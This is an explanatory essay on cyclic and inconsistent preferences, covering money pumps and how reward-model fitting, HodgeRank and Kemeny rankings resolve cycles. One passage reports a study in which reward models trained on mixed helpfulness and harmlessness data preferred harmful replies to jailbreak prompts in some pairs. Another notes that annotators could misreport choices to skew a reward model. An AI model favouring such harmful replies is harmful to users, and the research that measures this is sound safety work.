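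Another reply is that many philosophers accept chains of indifference like the coffee series, even though a trader could exploit those too. Gustafsson can answer that an indifferent person may refuse a trade, so the trader can't rely on her to accept. But small payments can turn the coffee series into a cycle, so anyone who accepts the series has some reason to accept cycles too.

Accepting them means changing other parts of decision theory. Suppose the professor's contract depends on the roll of a die.

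| Roll | Deal 1 | Deal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | B |
| 3 or 4 | B | C |
| 5 or 6 | C | A |

She prefers Deal 1's outcome on every roll, but the two deals give her the same chance of each contract. Under a standard principle, she should prefer a deal that is better whatever happens, and Baumann accepts that this principle needs modifying. He also restricts cycles to options that are all good or all bad, since otherwise a bad option could be better than a good one.

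### Describing the options more finely

Some apparent cycles disappear when we describe the options in more detail. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but mountaineering to staying at home. Perhaps staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. In that case "home when I could have gone to Rome" and "home when I could have gone mountaineering" are different options, and the preferences do not form a cycle.

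But we can do this to any cycle. If "pizza compared with spaghetti" is a different option from "pizza compared with saltimbocca", Fred has no cycle either. No option then ever appears in two comparisons, so the transitivity condition never applies. Baumann concludes that saving transitivity this way makes it trivial. He prefers to describe the options in the ordinary way and accept the cycles.

Gustafsson instead proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. It can be rational to care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that Rome was the alternative. So "home when I could have gone to Rome" is the same outcome as "home without cowardice". Someone who prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home without cowardice still has cyclic preferences.

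The restriction stops transitivity from being empty, but it requires a judgement about what people may rationally care about. The professor could say that she dislikes paying to keep A when she could have kept it for free. If that dislike is reasonable, "A less 20 dollars when I could have had A free" is a different option from "A less 20 dollars", and she may refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that she knows she won't keep A for free anyway, so she should treat that opportunity as already lost. Whether the pump works depends on whether her dislike is reasonable, and we can't determine that from the rules of consistency alone.

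A comment under *a confusion about preference orderings* makes a more extreme version of this point. Standard decision theory can apply to preferences over whole histories of the world, so an agent that keeps paying to go around a cycle might like that history best. Its preferences would then be consistent, and it would be getting what it wants.

### Should a cycle be repaired?

An agent acting on cyclic preferences, whether its own or other people's, has to decide whether to replace them with a consistent ranking. One argument for replacing them is that a consistent agent can reach any acceptable outcome that an inconsistent one can. If an outcome is acceptable, we can put it at the top of the ranking, and a consistent agent with enough power will bring it about.

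This shows that a good ranking exists, but not how to find it. Opponents of repair object that specifying a complete utility function requires an answer to every question of value, including exactly how many times more a five-year-old's life is worth than an eighty-year-old's. Someone who doesn't know the answer has to invent one. A powerful agent that pursues a slightly wrong utility function may do much more harm than one that leaves decisions to others when it has no clear preference.

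Defenders of repair can reply that a consistent ranking can also give weight to other people's power to decide. Besides, an agent can't always avoid making the decision itself. If it finds 100 dollars and can give the money to Alice or Bob, giving it to either is better than leaving it on the ground, but choosing between them on the merits requires some view about how much each person's gain matters.

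Being unsure how options compare is a better reason to leave them unranked than to rank them in a cycle. The professor has a definite preference about every pair of contracts. If she came to doubt those preferences, she could withdraw one or more of them, which would also remove the cycle. The case against removing a cycle is stronger for a group whose majorities form a cycle like Condorcet's, because removing it means overruling a majority on at least one pair, although nobody has made a mistake.

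*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rationality doesn't require a single consistent set of preferences across all situations. It suggests that developers could build AI systems as tools whose preferences are only locally coherent and that no utility function can represent.

It is also unclear whether an inconsistent agent has any reason of its own to change. Suppose someone regards an apple as worth exactly one dollar and also exactly two. She would consider it fair to trade one dollar for an apple and the apple for two dollars, or to do the reverse. Enough of these trades would turn any sum of money into any other, so her preferences imply that all sums are equally good. Losing money therefore gives her no more reason to become more consistent than to become less so. The professor could similarly say that her 60 dollars bought three improvements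 that she wanted.

To answer this, she has to trust some of her preferences more than others. Her preference for A over A less 60 dollars is a good candidate, because those options differ only in money, while each preference in the cycle trades rank against salary. She therefore has a reason to keep it and revise the cycle. But that reason doesn't determine which of the three preferences to change, since reversing any one of them would remove the cycle.

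## What does a utility function learn from cyclic comparisons?

Fitting a utility function to comparisons removes any cycles in them, whether or not anyone has decided that the cycles should be removed. Scores can't form a cycle, so when the comparisons do, the fitted scores have to contradict some of them. Which ones they contradict depends on how lopsided the choices are for each pair and how often each pair appears in the data.

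### The loss

Developers usually fit Bradley-Terry scores by minimising the *logistic loss*. For one comparison, in which the agent chose option $w$ and rejected option $l$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_w - u_l)}}.$$

The loss for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice she made. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 2.3 if it was 10%. The computer adjusts the scores to make the total loss over all the comparisons as small as possible.

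Each comparison raises the score of the chosen option and lowers the score of the rejected one. The change is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so surprising choices change the scores more. In a cycle, these changes partly cancel, since "A over B" raises A's score but "C over A" lowers it. The scores settle where the changes balance, which happens when each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. We can use this condition to check the examples below by hand.

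A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, so its predicted preferences are transitive whatever the annotators chose. This is true however the model computes the scores, so more data or a bigger neural network can't make its predictions cyclic.

The procedure also gives no warning that the data contained a cycle. If an agent always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the best fit gives all three options the same score. If anything, perfectly consistent data cause more numerical trouble. If the agent instead always chooses A over C, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart, so there are no best-fitting scores. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty for large scores.

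### The nearest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general result about what this procedure learns. With unlimited data, it finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the agent's true choice probabilities. The distance they use is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. If the agent chooses A over B with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the divergence is

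$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

This is the average extra loss from predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. Suppose the agent chooses A over B 90% of the time. Even a model that predicts 90% has an average loss of 0.325, because it can't predict when the agent will choose B. A model that predicts 50% has an average loss of 0.693. The divergence is the difference, 0.368.

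The fitted scores minimise the average divergence over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the agent's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, every divergence can be zero at once, so the weights make no difference as long as the comparison graph is connected. Otherwise, a better prediction for one pair means a worse prediction for another, and the weights affect how accurately the scores predict each pair.

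Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial data on 16 items. They took choice probabilities from a Bradley-Terry model, then altered them so that no set of scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. They trained a small neural network on each version. With 131,072 comparisons, both networks came close to the same scores, but their predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. More comparisons reduced both errors, but no amount of data could remove the part of the second error caused by the model's inability to match the altered probabilities.

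Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to collect comparisons that guarantees an exact fit. For each prompt, a developer draws the winner from a good source and, independently, the loser from a bad one. Suppose the good source writes response A 40% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the bad source writes A 10% of the time and B 20% of the time. Then A appears as the winner against B with probability $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, and B appears as the winner against A with probability $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. These odds of 4 to 1 equal the ratio of A's score, $0.4/0.1 = 4$, to B's score, $0.2/0.2 = 1$ (the Bradley-Terry scores are the logarithms of these). Such data can't produce a cycle. This consistency comes from the collection method and isn't evidence that anyone's preferences are consistent, because nobody has judged A against B. The guarantee fails if the developer makes each winner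 by editing the loser, because the two are then no longer independent.

### An even cycle and an uneven one

Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time. Every option wins 90% of its comparisons with one rival and 10% with the other, for an average of 50%. Equal scores predict this average, so they fit best, and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

An agent who tossed a coin for every answer would get the same scores, so the scores don't show whether an agent has three strong preferences or none. The model's average loss of 0.693 is no better than guessing. Recording the percentages for each pair separately could reduce the loss to 0.325, but the result wouldn't be a utility function.

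If she then trains a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, equal scores should not lead it to favour any of the three. But chance variation in training is likely to leave one score slightly above the others. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the chatbot may then learn to favour that response, even though it isn't better.

In the three-option example, the agent chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. If all three questions come up equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. As a check, each option's predicted win rates should have the same total as its actual ones. A's actual rates are 90% against B and 40% against C, and the scores predict 70% and 60%, so both totals are 130%. The totals for B and C also match, at 70% and 100%.

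| Choice | How often the agent makes it | Fitted prediction | Divergence | Divergence if the prediction were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 70% | 0.119 | 0.368 |
| B over C | 60% | 40% | 0.083 | 0.020 |
| C over A | 60% | 40% | 0.083 | 0.020 |

The fitted order is A, C, B, which contradicts two of the agent's three usual choices, while the order A, B, C would contradict only one. But to put A well above B, and B above C, the model would have to put A even further above C, although the agent usually chooses C over A. Placing C in the middle instead gives two moderate errors with a smaller total divergence. The logistic loss depends on the size of the errors in the predicted probabilities, so minimising it can contradict more of the agent's usual choices than necessary.

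### Changing how often each question comes up

Suppose the agent's choice probabilities stay the same, but the data contain ten times as many comparisons of B with C. The fitted order becomes A, B, C, with A about 0.48 above B and B about 0.29 above C. The model now predicts B over C 57% of the time, close to the true 60%. It predicts C over A only 32% of the time, when the true rate is also 60%, but this error has less weight in the fit because C and A are compared less often.

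The order changes well before the ratio reaches ten. B and C have equal scores when their comparison is 2.5 times as common as each of the others, and B scores higher when the ratio is above that. Other proportions produce other orders.

| Relative frequency of A–B, B–C and C–A | Fitted order | Predicted chance of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | A, C, B | 70% |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | A, B, C | 62% |
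| 1 : 1 : 10 | C, A, B | 62% |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | B, C, A | 31% |

In the last row, nobody compares A with B. The two remaining questions don't form a loop, so the scores fit the data perfectly. But they imply that the agent would choose A over B 31% of the time, when she would actually do so 90% of the time. The utility function is most wrong about her strongest preference, and the error can't be detected from the data.

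Developers rarely set these proportions with cycles in mind. The pairs in a dataset usually depend on which responses the models wrote and which ones someone chose to show annotators. A partial check is to refit the scores with more weight on some pairs. If the agent's choices followed a Bradley-Terry model, the scores would change only by random error, so a larger change shows that the choices don't fit the model. The check can't reveal conflicts with comparisons that are missing from the dataset.

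Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) note in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that for win-or-lose data, even asking about every pair equally often doesn't guarantee that the scores cleanly recover the consistent part of the preferences.

The choice of pairs matters for consistent agents too, though for a different reason. With limited data, the scores are more accurate if the comparisons connect the options well. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, then tested them all on comparisons from the test portion of one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. A model trained on SHP, whose comparisons were well connected to the test pairs by their measure, got 78%. Models trained on the two less well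 connected datasets got 74% and 75%. Those two datasets focus on safety, while the test questions were more general, so subject matter may explain much of the gap. The test provides no evidence about cycles, because the correct answers came from another reward model and were therefore transitive.

### Average win rates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when every pair comes up equally often, the fitted order matches the order of the options' *Borda counts*. An option's Borda count is its average win rate against the other options. In the three-option example, the averages are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B, so the fitted order is A, C, B.

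The proof uses the condition that every option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose A has a higher fitted score than B. The model then predicts that A beats each other option more often than B does, and that A beats B more than half the time. A's predicted average win rate is therefore higher than B's. Since each option's predicted average equals its actual average, A's actual average is higher too.

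The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give every option any score, and even sampling. When B and C were compared ten times as often, the fitted order was A, B, C, although C still had a higher average win rate than B.

Borda counts can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A's average win rate is therefore 60% and B's is 65%, so the fitted scores put B first. Those scores imply that B beats A about 54% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time. B scores higher because it beats C more often than A does, although C has no direct bearing on whether A is better than B.

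### Data from people who disagree

Reward models usually learn from many annotators, without any record of who made which choice. The Borda result then means that the developer is using a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. A reward model would favour red, although three of the five people like blue best.

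If we remove green, blue beats red by three votes to two. So whether the reward model scores blue or red higher depends on the presence of green, which nobody likes best, in the data. For a chatbot, adding a set of poor responses to the data could change which of two good responses gets the higher score, even if nobody changes their mind about either.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. If the three people who like blue best claim to rank the colours blue, green, red, then blue still has 6 points, but red falls to 4 and green rises to 5, so blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have the same incentive to misreport their preferences to influence a reward model. To do this, they would need some idea of how other people were answering.

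Averaging win rates also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. The reward model learns to score this information low, although it would help a minority a great deal and inconvenience the majority only slightly.

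Fitting the same answers in another way would not solve this problem, because the answers don't determine which option has the higher average value. Suppose everyone values option A at 0. In one population, half the people value B at 3 and half value it at −1, so B's average value is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average value is −1. Half the people choose B over A in both populations, so the comparisons are identical even though B is better than A on average only in the first.

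Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied what happens when a dataset mixes two standards of judgement. They used comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of the pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness and 25% for one trained on the mixture.

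The researchers had relabelled half of the data using a language model so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which standard applied. The experiment therefore shows how mixing standards can affect a model that has no information about which one is in use, and the effect may be smaller in ordinary data. They reduced the harmful preferences from 25% to 13% by training a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer and then judging each answer by the bottom of its range. The new model was 66% accurate at picking the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations, compared with 68% for the standard one.

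### Do similar scores mean similar value?

In an informal 2022 experiment, a researcher trained a small neural network on choices between items from an ordered list, using the logistic loss. When the choices followed the list perfectly, the network learned utilities that were in the right order and roughly evenly spaced. It still recovered the order when 10% of the choices were random. When the researcher introduced cycles into the choices, the network still learned approximately the original order, but the utilities near a cycle bunched together.

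The researcher suggested that this bunching might be informative, because options that an agent can't reliably tell apart may have similar values. Training on simple comparisons might then reveal the distances between options, which would otherwise require von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery questions.

An agent can easily tell options apart even when they get equal scores. In the even cycle, she chooses the same way 90% of the time in every pair, but all three options get the same score because each one beats one of the others and loses to the other by the same margin.

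The same thing happens when a cycle is part of a longer list. Suppose the first of five options beats all the others, the last loses to all the others, and the middle three form a cycle. Each of the middle three beats the last option and one of the other two in the cycle, so it wins two of its four comparisons. All three have the same average win rate and therefore the same score, however strong the agent's preferences between them are.

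We have to check the individual pairs to find out whether bunched scores mean similar value. Two options may well be similar in value if the agent splits her choices nearly evenly between them, but if she strongly favours one, their scores are close for some other reason. We can also compare the model's loss with that of a coin toss. The two losses are identical for the even cycle, which shows that the scores contain no information about her choices.

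We should be equally cautious about the even spacing in the first part of the experiment. Perfectly consistent choices have no best-fitting scores, because the loss keeps falling as the scores spread out. The spacing the network learned therefore depended partly on its design and on when training stopped.

### Uneven attention

Annotators can split almost evenly between two options that aren't close in value. For example, one of two pieces of medical advice may contain a dangerous error that is hard to spot. An annotator who misses it may be as likely to choose that advice as the other. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, calls such a comparison "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close".

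Xing's model gives each option a value $v$, which is how good the annotator would judge it to be if she considered everything relevant. The log odds that she chooses A over B are

$$\eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(v_A - v_B).$$

The multiplier $\beta_{AB}$ measures how strongly the difference between A and B affects her choice. It is zero if she notices nothing relevant. The default $\eta_{AB}$ covers influences such as the answers' order or formatting.

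If there are no defaults and the multiplier is the same for every pair, the log odds around any loop add up to zero. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce her choices exactly, and uniformly low attention only shrinks the gaps between the scores. If the multiplier varies between pairs, the loop sums are generally not zero, so no set of scores can fit her choices exactly.

In Xing's example, the true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The annotator notices most of the difference between B and C but little of what makes A better than either. Multipliers of 0.4 for A–B, 0.2 for A–C and 2 for B–C give her the following choices.

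| Pair | Difference in value | Multiplier | Log odds | How often she chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The loop sum is $0.4 + 2 - 0.4 = 2$. She usually chooses correctly in every pair, but the fitted scores put B above A. These are almost the same percentages as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, where they came from a group of people with different values. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether people disagree or one person is paying uneven attention.

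Her majority choices do not form a cycle, and without defaults they never would. A multiplier can shrink a difference but can't reverse it, so any majority favours the better option. A cycle like the one in the three-option example would require at least one default strong enough to outweigh a real difference in value. Uneven attention alone distorts the strengths of her preferences, which is enough to make the fitted order wrong.

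More answers to the same questions don't separate the utility difference from the multiplier, because the data determine only their product. Log odds of 0.4 could come from a difference of 2 with a multiplier of 0.2, or a difference of 0.2 with a multiplier of 2. Even if we knew the multiplier, we would need more answers when attention is low. Each time the multiplier halves, we need roughly four times as many to work out which of two options is better.

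Xing looked for non-zero loop sums in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. In simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, random error alone produced 2.5% on average and rarely reached 4.2% ($p = 0.008$).

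So a single score per model probably can't fit these votes exactly, but it comes very close. The scores predicted the votes worse than the observed percentages did by only 0.0034 bits per vote, and some of that gap was random error. (A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.) The evidence against an exact fit was also weaker when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models ($p = 0.06$). The votes come from many people asking about many different things, so the inconsistency could be due to pooling instead of uneven attention.

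Xing suggests recording how long annotators take, since response times may contain information that their choices don't. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so a slow answer was a sign of a small difference. But the angles were in plain view, whereas someone who overlooks a dangerous error in medical advice may answer quickly because she doesn't know it is there.

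## How can the consistent part be separated from the cyclic part?

To separate the consistent part of an agent's preferences from the cyclic part, we can fit a utility function and subtract the fitted differences from the observed strengths. The utilities describe the consistent part, and the remainder describes the cyclic part. The utilities alone don't show whether there was a cycle. In the three-option example, fitting Bradley-Terry scores produced the order A, C, B, even though the preferences were cyclic.

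*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents a method, later called *HodgeRank*, for separating the consistent part from the cyclic part. The name comes from Hodge theory, a branch of geometry, but the calculation is ordinary least squares.

### Fitting the differences

As before, let $s(i,j)$ be the strength of the agent's preference for option $i$ over option $j$. It could be a margin, a logarithm of odds or an average difference in ratings. HodgeRank chooses the utilities that minimise

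$$\sum_{\text{compared pairs}} w_{ij}\,\big(u_i - u_j - s(i,j)\big)^2,$$

where the weight $w_{ij}$ is usually the number of times she compared the two. The cyclic part is the remainder, $r(i,j) = s(i,j) - (u_i - u_j)$.

At the minimum, a small change to any one utility must make no difference to the sum. This requires the weighted remainders at each option to cancel:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, r(i,j) = 0.$$

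In the cyclic part, each option's advantages over some options balance its disadvantages against others, so it gives no reason to rank any option above another overall. If the agent has compared every pair equally often, the condition also gives the utilities. With their average set to zero, $u_i$ is the sum of $i$'s strengths against all the other options, divided by the number of options.

In the three-option example, the margins are 0.8 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. A's utility is therefore $(0.8 - 0.2)/3 = 0.2$, C's is 0 and B's is −0.2.

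| Pair | Margin | Difference in utility | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The margins sum to 1.2 around the loop. Utility differences always sum to zero around a loop, so the cyclic part accounts for the whole 1.2, with 0.4 on each edge.

The squared margins add up to 0.72. The squared utility differences account for 0.24 of this and the squared cyclic parts for 0.48, so two thirds of the total is cyclic. The two amounts always add up to the total because the products of each pair's utility difference and cyclic part sum to zero. In that sum, each $u_i$ is multiplied by the sum of the cyclic parts of option $i$'s margins over the other options, which is zero.

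Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to judge how reliable the ranking is. A small cyclic part means that the utilities account for nearly all of the pairwise preferences. When it is large, Jiang and colleagues see no reason to think the utilities are more informative than the cyclic part.

The size of the cyclic part depends on how we measure preference strength. In the example, the cyclic share falls from 67% to 58% if we use log-odds instead of margins. An agent whose choices follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly has no cyclic part on the log-odds scale, but she can have a small one on margins. If she chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 93%, her margins have a loop sum of about 0.14, even though her preferences are consistent under the model.

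When every pair is compared equally often, HodgeRank on margins gives the same order as the Borda counts, and so the same order as the logistic scores. Jiang and colleagues see their method as extending the Borda count to incomplete and unbalanced data, where the weights can change the order. If the example contains ten times as many comparisons of B with C, the order becomes A, B, C, as it did with the logistic fit. The cyclic part is then 0.06 on the edge between B and C and 0.57 on each of the others, because the fit gives more weight to errors on frequently compared pairs.

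### Triangles and gaps

One component of the cyclic part comes from triangles, which are sets of three options where the agent has compared every pair. The rest, which Jiang and colleagues call *harmonic*, comes from longer loops around gaps in the comparison graph.

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, each by 1 point, and has never compared A with C or B with D. All four utilities are equal, and her preferences are entirely cyclic. But the graph of her comparisons contains no triangles, so checking only triangles would miss the cycle.

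Now suppose she compares A with C. This creates two triangles, with loop sums

$$s(A,B)+s(B,C)+s(C,A) \quad\text{and}\quad s(A,C)+s(C,D)+s(D,A).$$

The two sums add up to 4 whatever she answers, because $s(C,A)$ and $s(A,C)$ cancel. The new comparison therefore can't remove the inconsistency, but it can help locate it. If she prefers A to C by 2 points, the first triangle sums to 0 and the second to 4, so the conflict is among A, C and D.

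A large harmonic piece is therefore a reason to collect some of the missing comparisons. If every pair has been compared, the harmonic piece is zero, and checking the triangles is enough. Ratings can produce a nearly complete graph even when most people have rated few items. In a set of film ratings released by Netflix, 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but less than 0.22% of film pairs had no customer who had rated both.

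Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency comes from triangles, we can trust the broad ranking but not the order of neighbouring options. Their example is gourmets who disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This is reasonable when the triangles with large loop sums contain options of similar utility. It doesn't follow from the decomposition alone, because in a complete graph all the inconsistency comes from triangles, including any formed by the best option, the worst and one in the middle, so we have to check which triangles are responsible.

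### Six films and seven currencies

The Netflix data contain ratings from 480,000 customers over 74 months. Jiang and colleagues chose six films whose average ratings drifted up or down over that period, which makes those averages hard to compare. They used only pairs of ratings that the same customer gave in the same month. In one version of the analysis, the strength for a pair was the share of these customers who rated the first film higher minus the share who rated it lower.

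| Film | Score on a review site | Average customer rating | HodgeRank utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shakespeare in Love* | 85 | 3.87 | 0.138 |
| *Witness* | 77 | 3.86 | 0.107 |
| *October Sky* | 76 | 3.93 | 0.111 |
| *The Waterboy* | 66 | 3.38 | −0.252 |
| *Interview with the Vampire* | 65 | 3.71 | −0.012 |
| *Dune* | 44 | 3.49 | −0.092 |

The paper presents the HodgeRank order as a better predictor of the review scores than the average ratings. The HodgeRank order agrees with the review scores on 12 of the 15 pairs of films, and the average ratings agree on 11, so the evidence for an improvement is a difference of one pair.

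Loop sums are more useful for judging whether a triangle casts doubt on a ranking. Jiang and colleagues divide a triangle's loop sum by three to get the average cyclic strength per edge, then divide that by the gap in utility between two of its films. The ratio exceeded 1 in only two cases, both for the gap between *Witness* and *October Sky*. It was 3.6 in the triangle with *The Waterboy* and 4.1 in the triangle with *Interview with the Vampire*. The gap was only about 0.004, so even a small inconsistency could exceed it. This suggests that the data don't determine which of these two films customers prefer.

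The paper also reports the cyclic share of the squared strength under three measures of strength: 0.30, 0.77 and 1.15. A share can't exceed 1, so the last figure must be wrong, and the other two deserve some caution.

Exchange rates are an example with no cyclic part. Let the strength for each pair of currencies be the logarithm of their exchange rate. A loop sum of zero then means that changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars makes no profit or loss. Jiang and colleagues found that the published rates among seven currencies met this condition up to the computer's rounding error. Each currency therefore has a single value, whose logarithm is its "utility". Traders who exploit discrepancies help to remove them, but agreement this exact probably means the publisher calculated some rates from others.

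### Armstrong's energy rule

Stuart Armstrong arrived at nearly the same calculation while looking for a way to combine partial preferences into one utility function. In his first approach, he turned each partial preference into its own small utility function and added them up. An option that a partial preference didn't mention got a neutral value.

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, A to C, B to D and B to E, all with strength 1. Each preference gives half a point to the preferred option and takes half a point from the other.

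| Option | Adding up | Least squares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

Adding up the comparisons gives A and B equal scores, although the only direct comparison between them favours A. B ties with A because it also beats D and E, which nobody has compared with A. If B beat one more option, it would score higher than A.

Adding up also exaggerates the gap between A and C. The gap is 1 with only the preferences for A over B and B over C. Including the preference for A over C raises it to 2, although that preference has a strength of 1 and already follows from the other two.

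Armstrong's first method went wrong by in effect assuming that the person was indifferent between A and D, when she had never compared them. In a complete graph with equal weights, the HodgeRank utilities are proportional to each option's total strength, which is the sum the method computes. The sums are therefore the utilities, up to a change of unit, that HodgeRank would give if we recorded every missing comparison as a tie.

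His replacement treats each preference as a spring between two options. A preference of strength $w$ has a rest length of $w$, and its energy is the squared difference between $w$ and the actual distance between the options. The best utility function has the lowest total energy. Each preference's energy depends only on the two options it compares, so missing comparisons no longer count as ties.

For A, B and C, the three preferences have a loop sum of $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Least squares spreads this evenly over the three comparisons, so the gaps from A to B and from B to C shrink from 1 to 2/3, and the gap from A to C grows from 1 to 4/3. The new gap from A to C lies between the 1 from the direct comparison and the 2 from going through B. The person's preferences contain no cycle, but they have a cyclic part because the strengths from A to B and from B to C don't sum to the strength from A to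 C.

The two methods differ in how they set the weights. HodgeRank can treat the strength of a preference and its importance as separate quantities. Armstrong uses one number for both, reasoning that people who only slightly prefer one thing to another usually also care little whether the ranking reflects that preference. Applying his rule to the margins in the three-option example still gives the order A, C, B, but it puts A 0.67 above B instead of 0.4, because the scores stay closer to the strong preference and more of the error falls on the weak ones.

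If the preferences fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, Armstrong gives each group the same average utility, as does HodgeRank's standard solution, but this choice is only a convention.

### Reversing as few preferences as possible

We could also overrule a few preferences and leave the rest unchanged, instead of adjusting all the strengths a little. A *minimum feedback arc set* is the smallest set of preferences that we have to remove to break every cycle. The *Kemeny ranking* is the order that reverses the fewest preferences or, if we count strengths, the order whose reversed preferences have the smallest total strength.

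In the three-option example, reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the cycle. To keep the total margin of the reversed preferences as small as possible, we reverse one of the two with a margin of 0.2. Reversing "C over A" gives the order A, B, C, and reversing "B over C" gives C, A, B. These orders are tied, so the rule doesn't determine whether C is the best option or the worst. Least squares puts C in the middle, which reverses both weak preferences.

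Liu, Chen and Yan (2026), in *Close and Sort*, give an example with four options in which counting and adding up strengths lead to different orders. The agent prefers C to A with strength 25, A to B with 15, A to D with 8, D to C with 6, B to C with 5 and B to D with 2. The strengths are log odds, but only their proportions affect the order. We can compare both orders with the one from least squares.

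| Rule | Order | Preferences reversed | Total strength reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the fewest preferences | A, B, D, C | 1 | 25 |
| Reverse the least total strength | C, A, B, D | 2 | 11 |
| Least squares | C, A, D, B | 3 | 13 |

When the strengths of the agent's preferences are known, there is little reason to just count reversals, which gives her strongest preference the same weight as her weakest. Liu and colleagues found that in 64% of 2,000 random examples with 32 options, the order with the fewest reversals did not minimise the total strength of the reversed preferences.

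Choosing between least squares and the weighted Kemeny ranking is harder. An important advantage of Kemeny's rule is that it never reverses a preference unless there is a cycle, while least squares can. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example without a cycle, A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, but least squares puts B above A, as the logistic fit did. Kemeny's rule is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to break cycles but otherwise respect what the agent chose.

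Least squares is better if we want to know how far apart the options are, since a Kemeny ranking gives only their order. The better choice also depends on where the inconsistency came from. If a similar bias affected every comparison around the loop, spreading the loop sum evenly removes it, as in the example of the three equally important attributes, where the fitted weights were correct. If a single answer was wrong, it would be better to find and discard it. With three options this is impossible, because any of the three answers could be the wrong one. With more options, one wrong answer leaves a recognisable pattern: every triangle containing that pair has the same non-zero loop sum (apart from its sign), and all the others sum to zero. Even if nobody notices the pattern, least squares reduces the effect of the error. With ten options and every pair compared, only a fifth of the error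 ends up in the fitted gap between the two options concerned.

Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the absolute errors instead of the squared errors, which makes the result less sensitive to a few large errors. In the three-option example, this method has no unique solution, because the total error is 1.2 however we divide it among the three pairs.

The Kemeny and Borda rankings can differ almost completely. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin that the option Kemeny's rule ranks first always has a higher Borda count than the one it ranks last, and that the Borda winner always ranks above the Borda loser in the Kemeny ranking. Any combination of orders that meets these two conditions is possible.

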